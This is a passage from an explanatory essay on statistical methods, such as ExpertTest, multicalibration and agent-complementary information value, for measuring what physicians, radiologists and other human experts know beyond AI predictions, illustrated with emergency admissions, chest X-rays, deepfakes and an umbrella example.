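1. Choose a measure of distance between cases. Pair the two closest cases, set them aside, pair the next closest, and continue until there are L pairs.
2. Choose a loss, such as the number of mistakes, and calculate it for the real decisions.
3. Toss a fair coin for each pair and swap its two decisions if the coin lands heads. Calculate the loss for the resulting artificial file.
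4. Repeat the previous step to get K artificial files, for example 1,000.
5. Find the share of artificial files with a lower loss than the real file, tossing a coin to settle each tie. Call this share τ.

Under the null hypothesis, the real file is drawn from the same distribution as the artificial ones, so its rank among them is random. A very small τ means the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost any reshuffling of them. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when τ is at most a chosen level α, and reports a p-value of α + 1/(K + 1), where the second term accounts for the limited number of artificial files.

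Alur and colleagues tried this on simulated data from the example in which an expert registers only the signs of X and U. The algorithm's mean squared error was 1.33. The expert's was 2.67, or 1.92 after the best linear rescaling. With 1,000 cases and 100 pairs matched on X, ExpertTest still detected the expert's private information 94% of the time. When the pairs were matched on both X and U, so that the expert had no private information, it gave a false alarm 3% of the time.

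### The result in the emergency room

The physicians in the bleeding study admitted 86% of the 3,617 patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome. The table compares their decisions with two simple rules based on the Glasgow-Blatchford score.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Share of patients with an adverse outcome admitted | Share of other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
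| Those the physicians chose | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

A cut-off of 7 gives the highest accuracy, but it sends home 27% of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome, compared with about 1% for the physicians. By these figures, a hospital that regards a missed case as more than about three times as bad as a needless admission would prefer the physicians' decisions to the cut-off of 7. The case for the physicians' decisions is weaker against the guideline cut-off of 1, which is more accurate than the physicians and misses only 2% of adverse outcomes.

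To test whether the physicians knew anything beyond the score's nine inputs, Alur and colleagues paired patients on those inputs and ran ExpertTest with 1,000 artificial files.

| Pairs | Swaps that add mistakes | Swaps that remove mistakes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

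With up to 1,000 pairs, the two patients in every pair were identical on all nine inputs. The evidence against the null hypothesis is strong with 250 or more pairs.

One can check the p-value for 100 pairs by hand. In 94, the two patients had the same outcome or received the same decision, so a swap leaves the number of mistakes unchanged. The other six pairs are discordant, meaning that a swap changes the loss. In five, the physicians admitted the patient who had an adverse outcome and sent the other home, so a swap adds two mistakes. In the remaining pair they did the reverse, so a swap removes two.

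Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely results. An artificial file has fewer mistakes than the real one only if the coin swaps the pair that the physicians got wrong and none of the other five, which is 1 result in 64. The two files tie if no pair swaps (1 result), or if the wrong pair and exactly one of the other five swap (5 results). About half of the ties count towards τ, so

τ = (1 + 6/2) / 64 = 4/64 = 0.0625

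The reported 0.061 differs slightly because it comes from 1,000 random files instead of all 64 possibilities. This calculation is a form of the sign test, an established test for paired data. A stricter auditor would count every tie in full and get 7/64, or about 0.11. With 250 pairs the choice hardly matters, since the two methods give about 0.001 and 0.002.

The calculation doesn't depend on the payoff S(D, Y). Every swap in a discordant pair either creates one missed case and one needless admission or removes one of each. The p-value is therefore the same whether a missed case is three times or 300 times as bad as a needless admission. An auditor can test for knowledge without first deciding how bad each mistake is.

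### A few dozen pairs carry the evidence

Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were discordant, and the other 956 did not affect the result. Discordant pairs are rare partly because the physicians admitted nearly everyone. If decisions and outcomes were unrelated, two patients picked at random would receive different decisions about 24% of the time and have different outcomes about 49% of the time, so about 12% of pairs would be discordant. Matching lowers the share further because similar patients tend to get the same decision and have the same outcome.

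Forty-four discordant pairs were enough here because the physicians were right in 42 of them. Weaker knowledge takes more data to detect. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert facing only discordant pairs. With 150 pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right in about 60% of them. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right in about 75% for the same chance of detection. At the bleeding study's rate of 44 discordant pairs per 1,000, an auditor would need about 3,400 matched pairs, or 6,800 patients, to find 150 discordant ones.

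A failure to reject the null hypothesis can mean very little. A physician who admits everyone produces no discordant pairs, so every artificial file ties with the real one and τ comes out near 0.5, whatever the physician knows. A reader can't tell this physician from one who knows nothing the AI lacks unless the auditor reports the number of discordant pairs along with the p-value.

### The error from inexact matches

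In the largest version of the test, 265 of the 1,808 pairs were not identical. Such pairs can produce false alarms. If one patient is slightly sicker on paper than the other, that patient is more likely both to be admitted and to have an adverse outcome. Swapping the physician's decisions will then tend to add mistakes even if the physician used only the file.

Alur and colleagues prove that the probability of a false alarm is at most

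α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

Here ε is the largest difference, in any pair, between the fair coin's probability of 1/2 and the probability the auditor should have used. For a pair with different decisions, let r be one patient's odds of admission, given their recorded features, divided by the other's. The difference for that pair is |1/(1 + r) − 1/2|, which is zero when the two patients have identical features.

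The guarantee weakens quickly as matching gets worse. Suppose that in the worst of 100 pairs, the chances of admission are 85% and 84.95%. Then ε is about 0.001, and the middle term is 0.095. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time might do so almost 15% of the time. This is an upper limit, and the actual rate may be much lower. But bad matching can make the test useless. In one simulation, an expert used only three recorded features, the auditor forced all 500 cases into 250 pairs, and ExpertTest wrongly found private information every time.

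Good matches are hard to find when there are many features. With d continuous features and n cases, the distance between paired cases shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) in the worst case. For nine features, halving that distance takes 2⁹, or 512, times as many cases. The bleeding study avoided the problem because the score converts blood results and other measurements into a few coarse steps, which gives many patients identical values.

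Other tests of conditional independence handle many features better, but they also require assumptions. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2018 that for continuous data, a test that limits false alarms under every distribution has no power to detect dependence. When matches are inexact, ExpertTest relies on the assumption that physicians treat nearly identical patients nearly alike.

### Could admission itself produce the pattern?

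In the bleeding study, the outcomes the hospital could record depended partly on the admission decision, because only admitted patients could have the urgent intervention that counted as an adverse outcome. If two patients have the same bleed, which a specialist would treat but which would also stop by itself, and only one is admitted, the records show an adverse outcome only for that patient. Even physicians who admitted patients at random would therefore seem to have insight.

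Alur and colleagues reply that specialists usually decide on these interventions and that the records show which discharged patients returned. They say this "substantially mitigates" the problem, but they acknowledge that they saw only returns to the same hospital system, the dominant one in the region, and counted only returns for bleeding.

Leaving interventions to specialists stops emergency physicians from confirming their own predictions, but it doesn't provide a specialist for patients who went home. Still, the effect of this would have to be large to explain the whole result. Among the 1,000 pairs, the ratio of 42 to 2 means that the odds of a recorded adverse outcome were 21 times as high for the admitted patient. If 20% of the admitted patients in such pairs had a recorded adverse outcome, only about 1% of their discharged counterparts would have one. If the physicians had no private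 information, the records must have missed more than nine in ten of the discharged patients who would have counted as having an adverse outcome if admitted. Returns to other hospitals seem unlikely to account for so many. Bleeds that stopped untreated might account for more, but these records don't show how common they were.

The problem is harder when overseers act to change the outcome, as college advisers do. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapt ExpertTest to that setting and find five kinds of advice that meet a necessary but not sufficient condition for expert targeting.

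### Inputs that never repeat

No two patients have identical chest X-rays, though they may well share nine coarse measurements. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) therefore relaxes the definition of a match, grouping patients whom a chosen class of models, F, cannot distinguish, even if their features differ.

A subset S of patients is α-indistinguishable if, for every model f in F,

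|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Within the subset, no model in the class F is more than weakly related to the outcome. (The auditor chooses the tolerance α, which is unrelated to the significance level of ExpertTest.) A multicalibrated partition divides all the patients into subsets of this kind. Knowing which subset a patient belongs to may help a lot in predicting the outcome, but once that is known, the models in F can add little.

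For a few models with yes-or-no answers, the auditor can group patients who receive the same answers. For a larger class of models, an algorithm can start with a rough prediction for everyone and repeatedly look for a model in the class that improves it. When no model improves it much, patients with similar predictions form a subset.

The auditor then checks whether the overseer's decisions predict outcomes inside each subset. If they do, a simple linear regression of Y on D within the subset will improve on every model in the class. For subset k, Alur and colleagues prove that

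error of the regression + 4·Cov_k(Y, D)² ≤ error of f + 2α

where "error" means mean squared error and f is any model in F. The proof has two parts. First, because the models can barely separate the patients in the subset, giving everyone the subset's average outcome is at most 2α worse than using the best model. Then, adding D to that average in a regression reduces the error by Cov(Y, D)²/Var(D). A decision or forecast between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4·Cov(Y, D)².

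A covariance of 0.05 therefore guarantees a gain of 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01, minus the error term of 2α. In the invented group of 100 patients with identical features, where the physician admits the 20 who take blood thinners, the covariance is 0.06 and the guaranteed gain is 0.0144. The actual gain is higher, at 0.0225, because the variance of the decisions is 0.16, below the maximum of 0.25.

An auditor can also use the covariance to test whether some model in F accounts for everything D adds within a subset, meaning that Y and D are independent once the model's answer is known. If the models give yes-or-no answers and one of them does this, the covariance between Y and D in that subset can't exceed √(α/2). An auditor who finds a covariance of 0.05 can therefore rule out such a model if α is below 0.005. The guaranteed gain is also positive under that condition.

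For their main example, Alur and colleagues took eight models from the leaderboard of a public chest X-ray competition, all trained on 224,316 images. The models and three radiologists judged which of 500 other patients had atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Over all 500 patients, the three radiologists and the models did about equally well.

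All eight models predicted atelectasis for 148 of the patients (29.6%). The radiologists' readings carried extra information about this group. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients who didn't have the condition and correctly identified 84.0% of those who did. The published percentages correspond to 42 patients without atelectasis and 106 with it, so we can check how much this radiologist added. The covariance is about 0.054, and α is zero because the models' answers don't vary within the group. The guaranteed gain is about 0.012, compared with an error of 0.203 from predicting the group's average for everyone.

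Accuracy would have hidden the information the radiologists added, because they didn't make noticeably fewer mistakes than the models. By the same counts, the radiologist above was right about 107 of the 148 patients, the other two were right about 97 and 107, and the models were right about 106. Alur and colleagues describe the radiologists as outperforming the models in this group, but they measure performance by correlation with the correct answer, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer.

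Two features of this example could exaggerate the radiologists' contribution. If the models calculate probabilities before giving a yes or no, a patient with a 95% chance of atelectasis and one with a 55% chance both get a "yes". The radiologists might only be recovering differences that the probabilities already show. And since other radiologists supplied the correct answers, some of the agreement may come from shared habits about what to call atelectasis. But the radiologists saw only the X-ray. In a hospital they might also examine the patient, so Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what radiologists can add.

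### Choosing what to hold fixed

An auditor can now condition on the recorded features, a class of models, or the output of one AI. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, apply all three approaches to the bleeding data. They use 2,893 patients to form groups and, for the class of models, another 724 to check the results. Their class contains all decision trees that reach a prediction after at most three yes-or-no tests on the nine inputs and the score.

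| Held fixed | How the patients divide | What a rejection rules out | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded features, X | 669 groups with identical inputs | That any formula based on these inputs captures what the physicians add | New or more finely recorded features |
| A class of models | 7 subsets | That any model in the class captures it | A richer class of models |
| One AI's output, A | One group for each score | That this score captures it | A better model, even with the same inputs |

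Holding the features fixed supports the strongest claim but divides the data most finely, into 669 groups averaging only about four patients each. ExpertTest handles this by pooling the evidence from all the pairs, which shows that physicians add information for some patients but not for which ones. An auditor who tests each group separately has to allow for 669 chances of a fluke, and few groups are large enough to give a significant result. Grouping by the score alone makes it much easier to see where physicians help, but shows only what they add to that one score. Their decisions were informative, for example, for patients with scores from 6 to 11 and for those just above and below the usual admission threshold.

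The seven subsets are a compromise, since the physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within them and so no small decision tree captured everything the physicians knew. But adding the decisions to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which Alur and colleagues do not count as a significant improvement because the confidence intervals overlap. Comparing the two errors for each patient would have been a more sensitive test. The gain is still small for experts who were right in 42 of 44 discordant pairs, because they admitted so many patients that their decisions rarely distinguished one patient from another.

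The 2023 study offers some evidence that much of what the physicians knew came from outside the score's nine inputs. Physicians can also add to the score by using those inputs better, but if that were their main advantage, it should have been clearer among pairs matched on the score alone than among pairs with identical inputs. It was not clearer. When Alur and colleagues matched 1,000 pairs on the score alone, 36 swaps added mistakes and 3 removed them, compared with 42 and 2 among pairs with identical inputs.

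### Findings that expire

Information from outside the nine inputs may still be in the hospital's records. The score groups haemoglobin readings into a few ranges, so two patients in the same range can have different readings, which the physician sees. Alur and colleagues therefore reran the test with the original measurements. No two patients matched exactly, but the 1,000 closest pairs were very similar. This time 36 swaps added mistakes and 6 removed them. The ratio fell from 21 to 6, but the evidence is still strong. The drop may be due to chance, or some of the physicians' apparent private information may have been ordinary laboratory results.

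Private information can be as ordinary as which hospital a patient went to. The study covered three hospitals, and the nine inputs don't record which one treated each patient. If one hospital receives sicker patients and also admits more of them, admission will predict adverse outcomes even among patients with identical inputs, though the physicians there might know nothing special about any individual. An auditor can check for this by matching patients within the same hospital. Once X includes the hospital, that information is no longer private.

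A model that can use more of the input may have the same effect. In another example from Alur and colleagues, volunteers looked at photographs of groups that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The algorithm had only 33 features from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of volunteers, but the volunteers' guesses still added information that no small decision tree could extract from the 33 features. A model that could use the whole photograph might extract that information, leaving the volunteers with no private information. The researchers accept that a richer class of models "could obviate the need for human expertise".

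Auditors often test people against old models. The eight X-ray models had appeared in a published evaluation by 2021. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, use a neural network with a design from 2017. They compare predictions made with and without a radiologist's reading, for five radiologists and five chest conditions. On average, the reading raised the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer by 0.387 nats, which means the probability rose by a typical factor of about 1.5. The radiologists added a good deal to this network, but an auditor would have to run the test again to find out whether they would add anything to a 2026 model given the same X-rays.

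## Measuring how much the extra information is worth

ExpertTest can detect knowledge without using a payoff. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for a second reader also needs to know how much that knowledge is worth, which depends on the stakes of the decision.

Guo and colleagues have the most developed method for valuing extra information, which grew out of *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They define the information's value as how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with it.

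### The best payoff from a signal

A signal V is anything a decision-maker can see before acting, such as recorded features, an AI's output or another person's decision. The ideal decision-maker knows how often each value of the signal occurs with each outcome. Write π(v, y) for that joint probability. After seeing v, the ideal decision-maker's belief about the outcome is

π(y | v) = π(v, y) / π(v)

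and they choose the decision with the highest expected payoff. (The published paper has a misprint here and divides by π(y), the prior probability of the outcome.) R(V) is the average payoff from acting this way, and R(∅) is the payoff from the best fixed decision without any signal. The information value of V is R(V) − R(∅).

A human's decision is also a signal, so R(D) is the best payoff anyone could get from knowing only what the human decided. It can be much higher than the payoff the human got. Someone who always makes the wrong yes-or-no decision gets a low payoff, but an ideal decision-maker who saw those decisions could do the opposite and always be right.

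The agent-complementary information value (ACIV) of V is what it adds to the best use of the decisions:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D, V) − R(D)

The "agent" can be a person, an AI or the two together. If V is the AI's output and D is the human's decision, the formula measures what the AI adds to the human. To measure what the overseer adds to the AI, an auditor swaps the two and calculates R(A, D) − R(A). Neither value can be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can always ignore a useless signal.

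### An umbrella, a human and a forecast

Guo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. The payoff is −100 for being caught in the rain without an umbrella, −50 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 otherwise, so taking one is better when the chance of rain exceeds 50/150, or one in three. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Without a signal, the best policy is never to take an umbrella, which gives an average payoff of −30.

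Now suppose a human takes an umbrella when they expect rain, and they are right 80% of the time whether or not it rains. They take it on 38% of days, and it rains on 63% of those. They leave it at home on the other 62%, and it rains on about 10% of those. An ideal decision-maker who saw only these decisions would copy them. Needless umbrellas reduce the average daily payoff by 7 and missed ones reduce it by 6, so R(D) = −13.

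A forecast is also right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the human's given the actual weather. On its own, it would be worth 17, the same as the human's decision. The table shows what happens when the ideal decision-maker has both.

| Human expects | Forecast | Share of days | Chance of rain | Best decision | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | 22% | 87% | Take | 1.4 |
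| Rain | Dry | 16% | 30% | Leave | 4.8 |
| Dry | Rain | 16% | 30% | Leave | 4.8 |
| Dry | Dry | 46% | 3% | Leave | 1.2 |

The costs add up to 12.2, so R(D, V) = −12.2 and the forecast adds only 0.8 to the human's decision. The gain comes entirely from the second row, the only one in which the forecast changes what to do. On those days, the expected cost is 35 with the umbrella and 30 without it. Saving 5 on 16% of days is worth 0.8 per day on average.

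The misprint matters in this example because dividing by π(y) removes the effect of rain being less common than dry weather. On days when the human and the forecast disagree, the decision-maker would then treat rain and dry weather as equally likely and take the umbrella. The average payoff would be −13.8, which is worse than using the human's decision alone.

Guo and colleagues also define an instance-level version (ILIV), which gives the value of one reading of the signal. A forecast of dry weather is worth about 1.3 on each day it occurs. A forecast of rain is worth nothing to someone who already has the human's decision, because it never changes the best choice.

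Assuming independent errors may overstate how useful the forecast is in practice. If the human and the forecast tended to make the same mistakes, they would disagree less often, and the 0.8 would shrink. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) find that the errors of people and language models are positively correlated on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. They also show that when a decision-maker doesn't know how good the AI is, this correlation makes it much harder to find a way of using the AI that is sure to help. The ideal decision-maker avoids this problem only because it knows π.

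### The value depends on the payoff

The next table keeps the weather, the human and the forecast the same and changes only the cost of a needless umbrella.

| Cost of a needless umbrella | Take it if the chance of rain exceeds | Value of the forecast alone | Value on top of the human's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 17% | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 33% | 17 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 | 6.4 |

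At a cost of about 43, the forecast is worth 18 on its own but adds nothing once the human's decision is known. The threshold is then 30%, which equals the chance of rain when the human and the forecast disagree, so following either one is equally good.

In the first row, the forecast is worth nothing alone but something in combination. When a needless umbrella costs only 10, leaving it at home makes sense only if the forecast is dry and the human also expects dry weather. Guo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the outcome depends on whether two random bits match, so either bit is useless without the other. An auditor who discards signals that have no value on their own can therefore miss valuable combinations. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models AI advice that overlaps with what the human knows, and predicts the opposite pattern, in which the second signal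 adds less than it is worth alone.

Shah and colleagues generalize the reasoning behind the second row of the umbrella table. They define "boundary regret" as the loss from sticking to the old decision after learning something new, and prove that its average equals the value of the information. If no reading of the signal would move the belief across a decision threshold, the signal has no value, however much it improves predictions. In one of their simulations, the human's signal improved predictions more than in any other condition, but its value was zero in every case because a safe option was always best.

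They then looked for the same effect in their chest X-ray data, which cover 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. They tried three payoffs. The first gave equal credit for correct calls on patients with and without the condition, and the other two gave five times as much credit for one or the other.

| Five times the credit for | Treat if the probability exceeds | Combinations in which the reading had any value | Average correlation between predictive gain and value | Strongest disagreements in which the reading had no value |
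|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 25 of 25 | 0.48 | 11% |
| Patients with the condition | 17% | 25 of 25 | −0.05 | 28% |
| Patients without it | 83% | 7 of 25 | −0.11 | 97% |

The radiologists and the network were the same throughout. In the last row, the network rarely gave a probability near 83%, so a radiologist's disagreement seldom changed which decision was best.

This matters when a hospital can have radiologists review only some of its images. With equal credit, choosing the 10% of cases with the highest expected boundary regret raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing the cases where the radiologist was likely to add most to the prediction raised it by 4.6 points, hardly more than the 3.9 from choosing at random. With the 83% threshold, no practical way of choosing cases raised the average payoff by more than about 0.003.

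### Checking every payoff at once

Hospitals may disagree on how much worse a missed case is than a needless treatment, and doctors may weigh the two differently for younger and older patients. Guo and colleagues therefore test all possible payoffs. This is feasible because any decision about a yes-or-no outcome is equivalent to a mixture of simple ones, each of which depends only on whether the probability is above or below some threshold μ.

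They score these simple decisions with V-shaped scoring rules. For thresholds up to one half, someone who believes the probability is p and answers as well as possible expects a score of

1/2 + |p − μ| / (2(1 − μ))

and the rules for higher thresholds are mirror images. Plotted against p, the score forms a V with its point at μ, where the decision-maker is indifferent between the two answers. The auditor calculates the value of each signal for thresholds from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. If one signal does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well for every payoff. Statisticians then call it more informative in the sense of David Blackwell, who developed the comparison around 1950. Clinical researchers use a related method, decision curve analysis, to evaluate predictive models over a range of thresholds.

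Often neither signal is better at every threshold. One AI may add more to the overseer's decisions at low thresholds and another at high ones, and the auditor then has to find out which thresholds matter. If one signal is better at every threshold, the hospital knows which to prefer, but it still has to specify a payoff to decide whether that signal is worth buying.

### Estimating the value from data

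In practice the auditor doesn't know π and has to estimate it from past cases. Guo and colleagues' algorithm has four steps.

1. Train one model to predict the outcome from V and D together, and another to predict it from D alone.
2. For each case, find the decision with the highest expected payoff according to each model.
3. Score both decisions against what actually happened.
4. Average the differences between the two scores.

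The auditor should train the models on some cases and score them on others (cross-validation). Every chest X-ray is different, so a flexible model can memorise the outcome for each training image. If it were scored on the same images, the X-rays would seem to predict the outcome perfectly. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reduce this risk by sorting similar images into groups. They choose the grouping that gives the best payoff on new cases, provided its payoff on the training cases is not much higher.

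The models also have to be well calibrated, which means that when they give a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on about 30% of those days. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual rates. Guo and colleagues prove that poor calibration of the first model can lower the estimated ACIV by at most

2 × (highest payoff − lowest payoff) × expected calibration error

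In the umbrella example, payoffs range from −100 to 0, so an average error of one percentage point could make the estimate 2 units too low. The forecast's true value on top of the human's decision was only 0.8 units.

The guarantee also doesn't cover overestimates, which can happen if the model that uses D alone is badly calibrated and makes R(D) look too low. And it compares the model only with versions that replace a given recommendation with a better action every time it appears. If it rains on 30% of days, a model that gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but it misses all the value of the forecast.

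The choice of model can change the estimate a good deal. For one set of chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated the information value of the images as 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with boosted decision trees. The neural network gave the lowest value even though it had the best quadratic score of the three. This is odd because the payoff was the quadratic score, so the two rankings should have agreed if the calculations used the same cases.

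Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the estimated beliefs are systematically wrong. They raised or lowered the log-odds of those beliefs by 1, which turns a probability of 50% into 73% or 27%. In simulations where the human's signal was worth nothing, distorting the beliefs that included that signal made it look valuable in 23% to 40% of cases.

### Chest X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays from a large teaching hospital in Boston. The outcome was cardiac dysfunction, which they defined by two blood tests, so the correct answers did not depend on other radiologists' opinions. They trained five image models and compared their predictions with the radiologists' written reports on 12,229 held-out images. They used the quadratic score as the payoff.

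Each of the five models added to the reports at least 20% of the value that an ideal decision-maker could gain from the reports and all the models together. The reports also added value to every model. Of the five models, a vision transformer added the most to the reports at every threshold, and Inception v3 added the least. A hospital choosing among the five could therefore pick the transformer without first agreeing on a payoff.

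The estimated value of the reports is probably too low, because a rule-based tool reduced each one to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", discarding much of what the radiologist had written.

The deepfake analysis used an experiment in which 5,524 people watched videos and said how confident they were that each was fake. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. Guo and colleagues defined the available information as everything contained in the first and final decisions, the AI's predictions, and seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

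| Signal | Share of the available value |
|---|---|
| First decisions, D₁ | about 15% |
| Final decisions, D₂ | about 30% |
| The AI's predictions, A | about 65% |

Seeing the AI's prediction roughly doubled the information in people's decisions, but the decisions still missed most of what the prediction could have added. Guo and colleagues conclude that people were relying on the AI without processing the information in its predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who copied the predictions exactly would have produced final decisions with the full 65%. They must have moved only partway toward the AI's predictions, or followed them only some of the time.

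Comparing individual features gives some idea of what information each party had already used. Knowing whether a face flickered added more to people's first decisions than to the AI's predictions, which suggests the AI had already made more use of it. Knowing whether a video showed a person with dark skin added more to the AI's predictions than to people's decisions. An auditor can find such differences without asking anyone how they decided, but the differences don't show whether people used the feature itself or something that tends to accompany it.

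### Does a more complementary AI help people more?

ACIV describes what an ideal decision-maker could gain. Guo and colleagues ran an experiment with 421 participants in the United States to test whether it also predicts which AI helps real people more. Each participant guessed the sale prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's prediction.

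The researchers designed two AIs to differ in how much they complemented participants' knowledge. They relabelled two of the six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, so that participants could make little sense of them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that participants could understand. Their average errors were nearly the same, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but the first could add more to what people already knew. The researchers estimated that ideal use of its predictions on top of people's guesses would reduce the average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the second.

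One group of participants saw only the prediction. A second group also saw how much each feature had raised or lowered it, calculated with SHAP, a standard method of dividing a prediction among its inputs. A third group saw the SHAP figures with highlights on the features that contributed most to the prediction's complementary value, a version Guo and colleagues call ILIV-SHAP. The table shows how many percentage points the average error fell between the first and second guesses.

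| Display | AI with more to add | AI with less to add |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All displays | 6.24 | 5.96 |

Overall, the two AIs differed by 0.28 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.555). Without the highlights, the AI with less to add did slightly better. So in this experiment, ACIV did not by itself predict which AI would help people more.

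With the more complementary AI, the highlights improved the result by about one point compared with either of the other displays. They made it about one point worse with the less complementary AI, perhaps because they drew attention to features participants had already considered. The reported p-values for the improvement, 0.002 and 0.010, probably overstate the evidence because the tests treat a participant's 12 houses as independent observations.

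Guo and colleagues also compared four tasks from an earlier dataset of 1,088 people who received AI advice. The AI had the most to add in recognising art and sarcasm, and advice reduced people's errors most in those two tasks. But in the other two, errors fell less where the AI had more to add, and four tasks are too few to establish a pattern. In all four, people gained much less from the advice than they could have.

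### Pricing explanations and finding what others missed

The same calculation can show whether an explanation of an AI's output is likely to help. An explanation calculated from the recorded features and the prediction adds no information to them, so it is worthless to an ideal decision-maker who has both. It can help only people who would otherwise miss something. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore propose measuring, before running a full study, how much an explanation would add to decisions that people make without it.

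They tested this on two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the available information. Explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, but the 7-point gain came from highlighting words at random, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with what the explanations conveyed. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations added almost no information beyond what people's decisions already contained, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The researchers could have calculated in advance that explanations were unlikely to help much.

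In a third test, auditors had to tell whether a small language model had trained on toxic comments, using a list of the internal features that mattered most to its output. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated the human auditors. An ideal auditor would have gained almost nothing from seeing more than three features, but the simulated auditors kept improving up to five. Even then, their accuracy was only 4 points higher than without the list, far below what the features made possible.

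*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) uses complementary value to train a language model. The model reads a text, such as a radiology report, and a recommendation from another source, such as an image model. It then lists findings from the text that the recommendation seems to have missed. During training, its reward depends on how much the findings would improve on the best decision possible from the recommendation alone, and it gets no reward for findings that are not in the text.

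They tested the method on content moderation with 232 participants, who judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation from one demographic group of raters, and the correct answer was the majority view of all raters. With only that recommendation, participants were right 49.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60.9% when they also saw the model's findings. It was 48.2% when they instead saw predictions from another model, even though those predictions contained more information about the correct answer than the findings did. Participants may have had no way to judge when to trust a bare prediction over their own view, whereas they could check a finding against the conversation.

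Language models can also benefit from the findings. Given a paper and its human reviews, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 76.6% accurate at judging whether a conference had accepted the paper. Adding the findings raised its accuracy to 78.9%, even though they all came from those reviews.

Two physicians who reviewed the model's findings on heart patients mostly agreed with them, but one noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of cardiac problems. The method can also miss rare findings, like Meehl's broken leg, because it discards any that occur too rarely for a reliable estimate of their value.

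## When a decision is a poor stand-in for what the person knew

To calculate what a radiologist adds to an AI, an auditor uses the radiologist's decision as a stand-in for everything the radiologist knew. Guo and colleagues call such a decision a proxy that "approximately summarizes the information the human uses". Sometimes the summary is complete, but it can also leave out nearly everything. If an audit finds no private information, the radiologist may still have had some that the decision didn't reveal.

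### When a decision is enough

The decision D captures everything relevant that the overseer privately knew if

Y ⊥ U | (X, D)

This means an auditor who has the recorded features X and the decision D could not predict the outcome Y any better by also learning the private information U. In the group of 100 patients with identical features, the condition holds for the physician who admits exactly those on blood thinners, because the decision shows how each patient answered the question. It fails for the physician with the 10% threshold, who asks the same question and admits everyone. An auditor can't check the condition directly because it involves U.

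When the condition fails, theory at least gives the direction of the error. A signal is a garbling of another if one could produce it from the other by merging values or adding random noise, without any further knowledge of the outcome. A decision based on U is a garbling of U. Among patients with the same recorded features,

Pr(D = d | Y = y) = Σᵤ B(d | u) × Pr(U = u | Y = y)

where B(d | u) is the probability that an overseer with information u makes decision d. By Blackwell's theorem, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out, a garbled signal never allows a higher best payoff than the original, whatever the decision problem. For an auditor, the theorem means that

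R(X, D) − R(X) ≤ R(X, U) − R(X)

The left side is what an audit can measure, and the right side is the value of the overseer's private information. Caplin and Dean (2014) prove a version of this in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* for people who choose the best action given their beliefs. What such a person has learned is at least as informative as what an analyst can reconstruct from their choices. The analyst recovers one "revealed posterior" for each action, the probability of the outcome given that action. If the person takes the same action at several different beliefs, the revealed posterior is only the weighted average of those beliefs.

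A positive finding is therefore more informative than a null one. If decisions are worth 5 units, the overseer's information is worth at least 5, setting aside sampling error and cases where the decision itself changes the outcome. But the information could be worth anything from nothing to a great deal if the decisions are worth nothing.

### Four beliefs and a yes-or-no record

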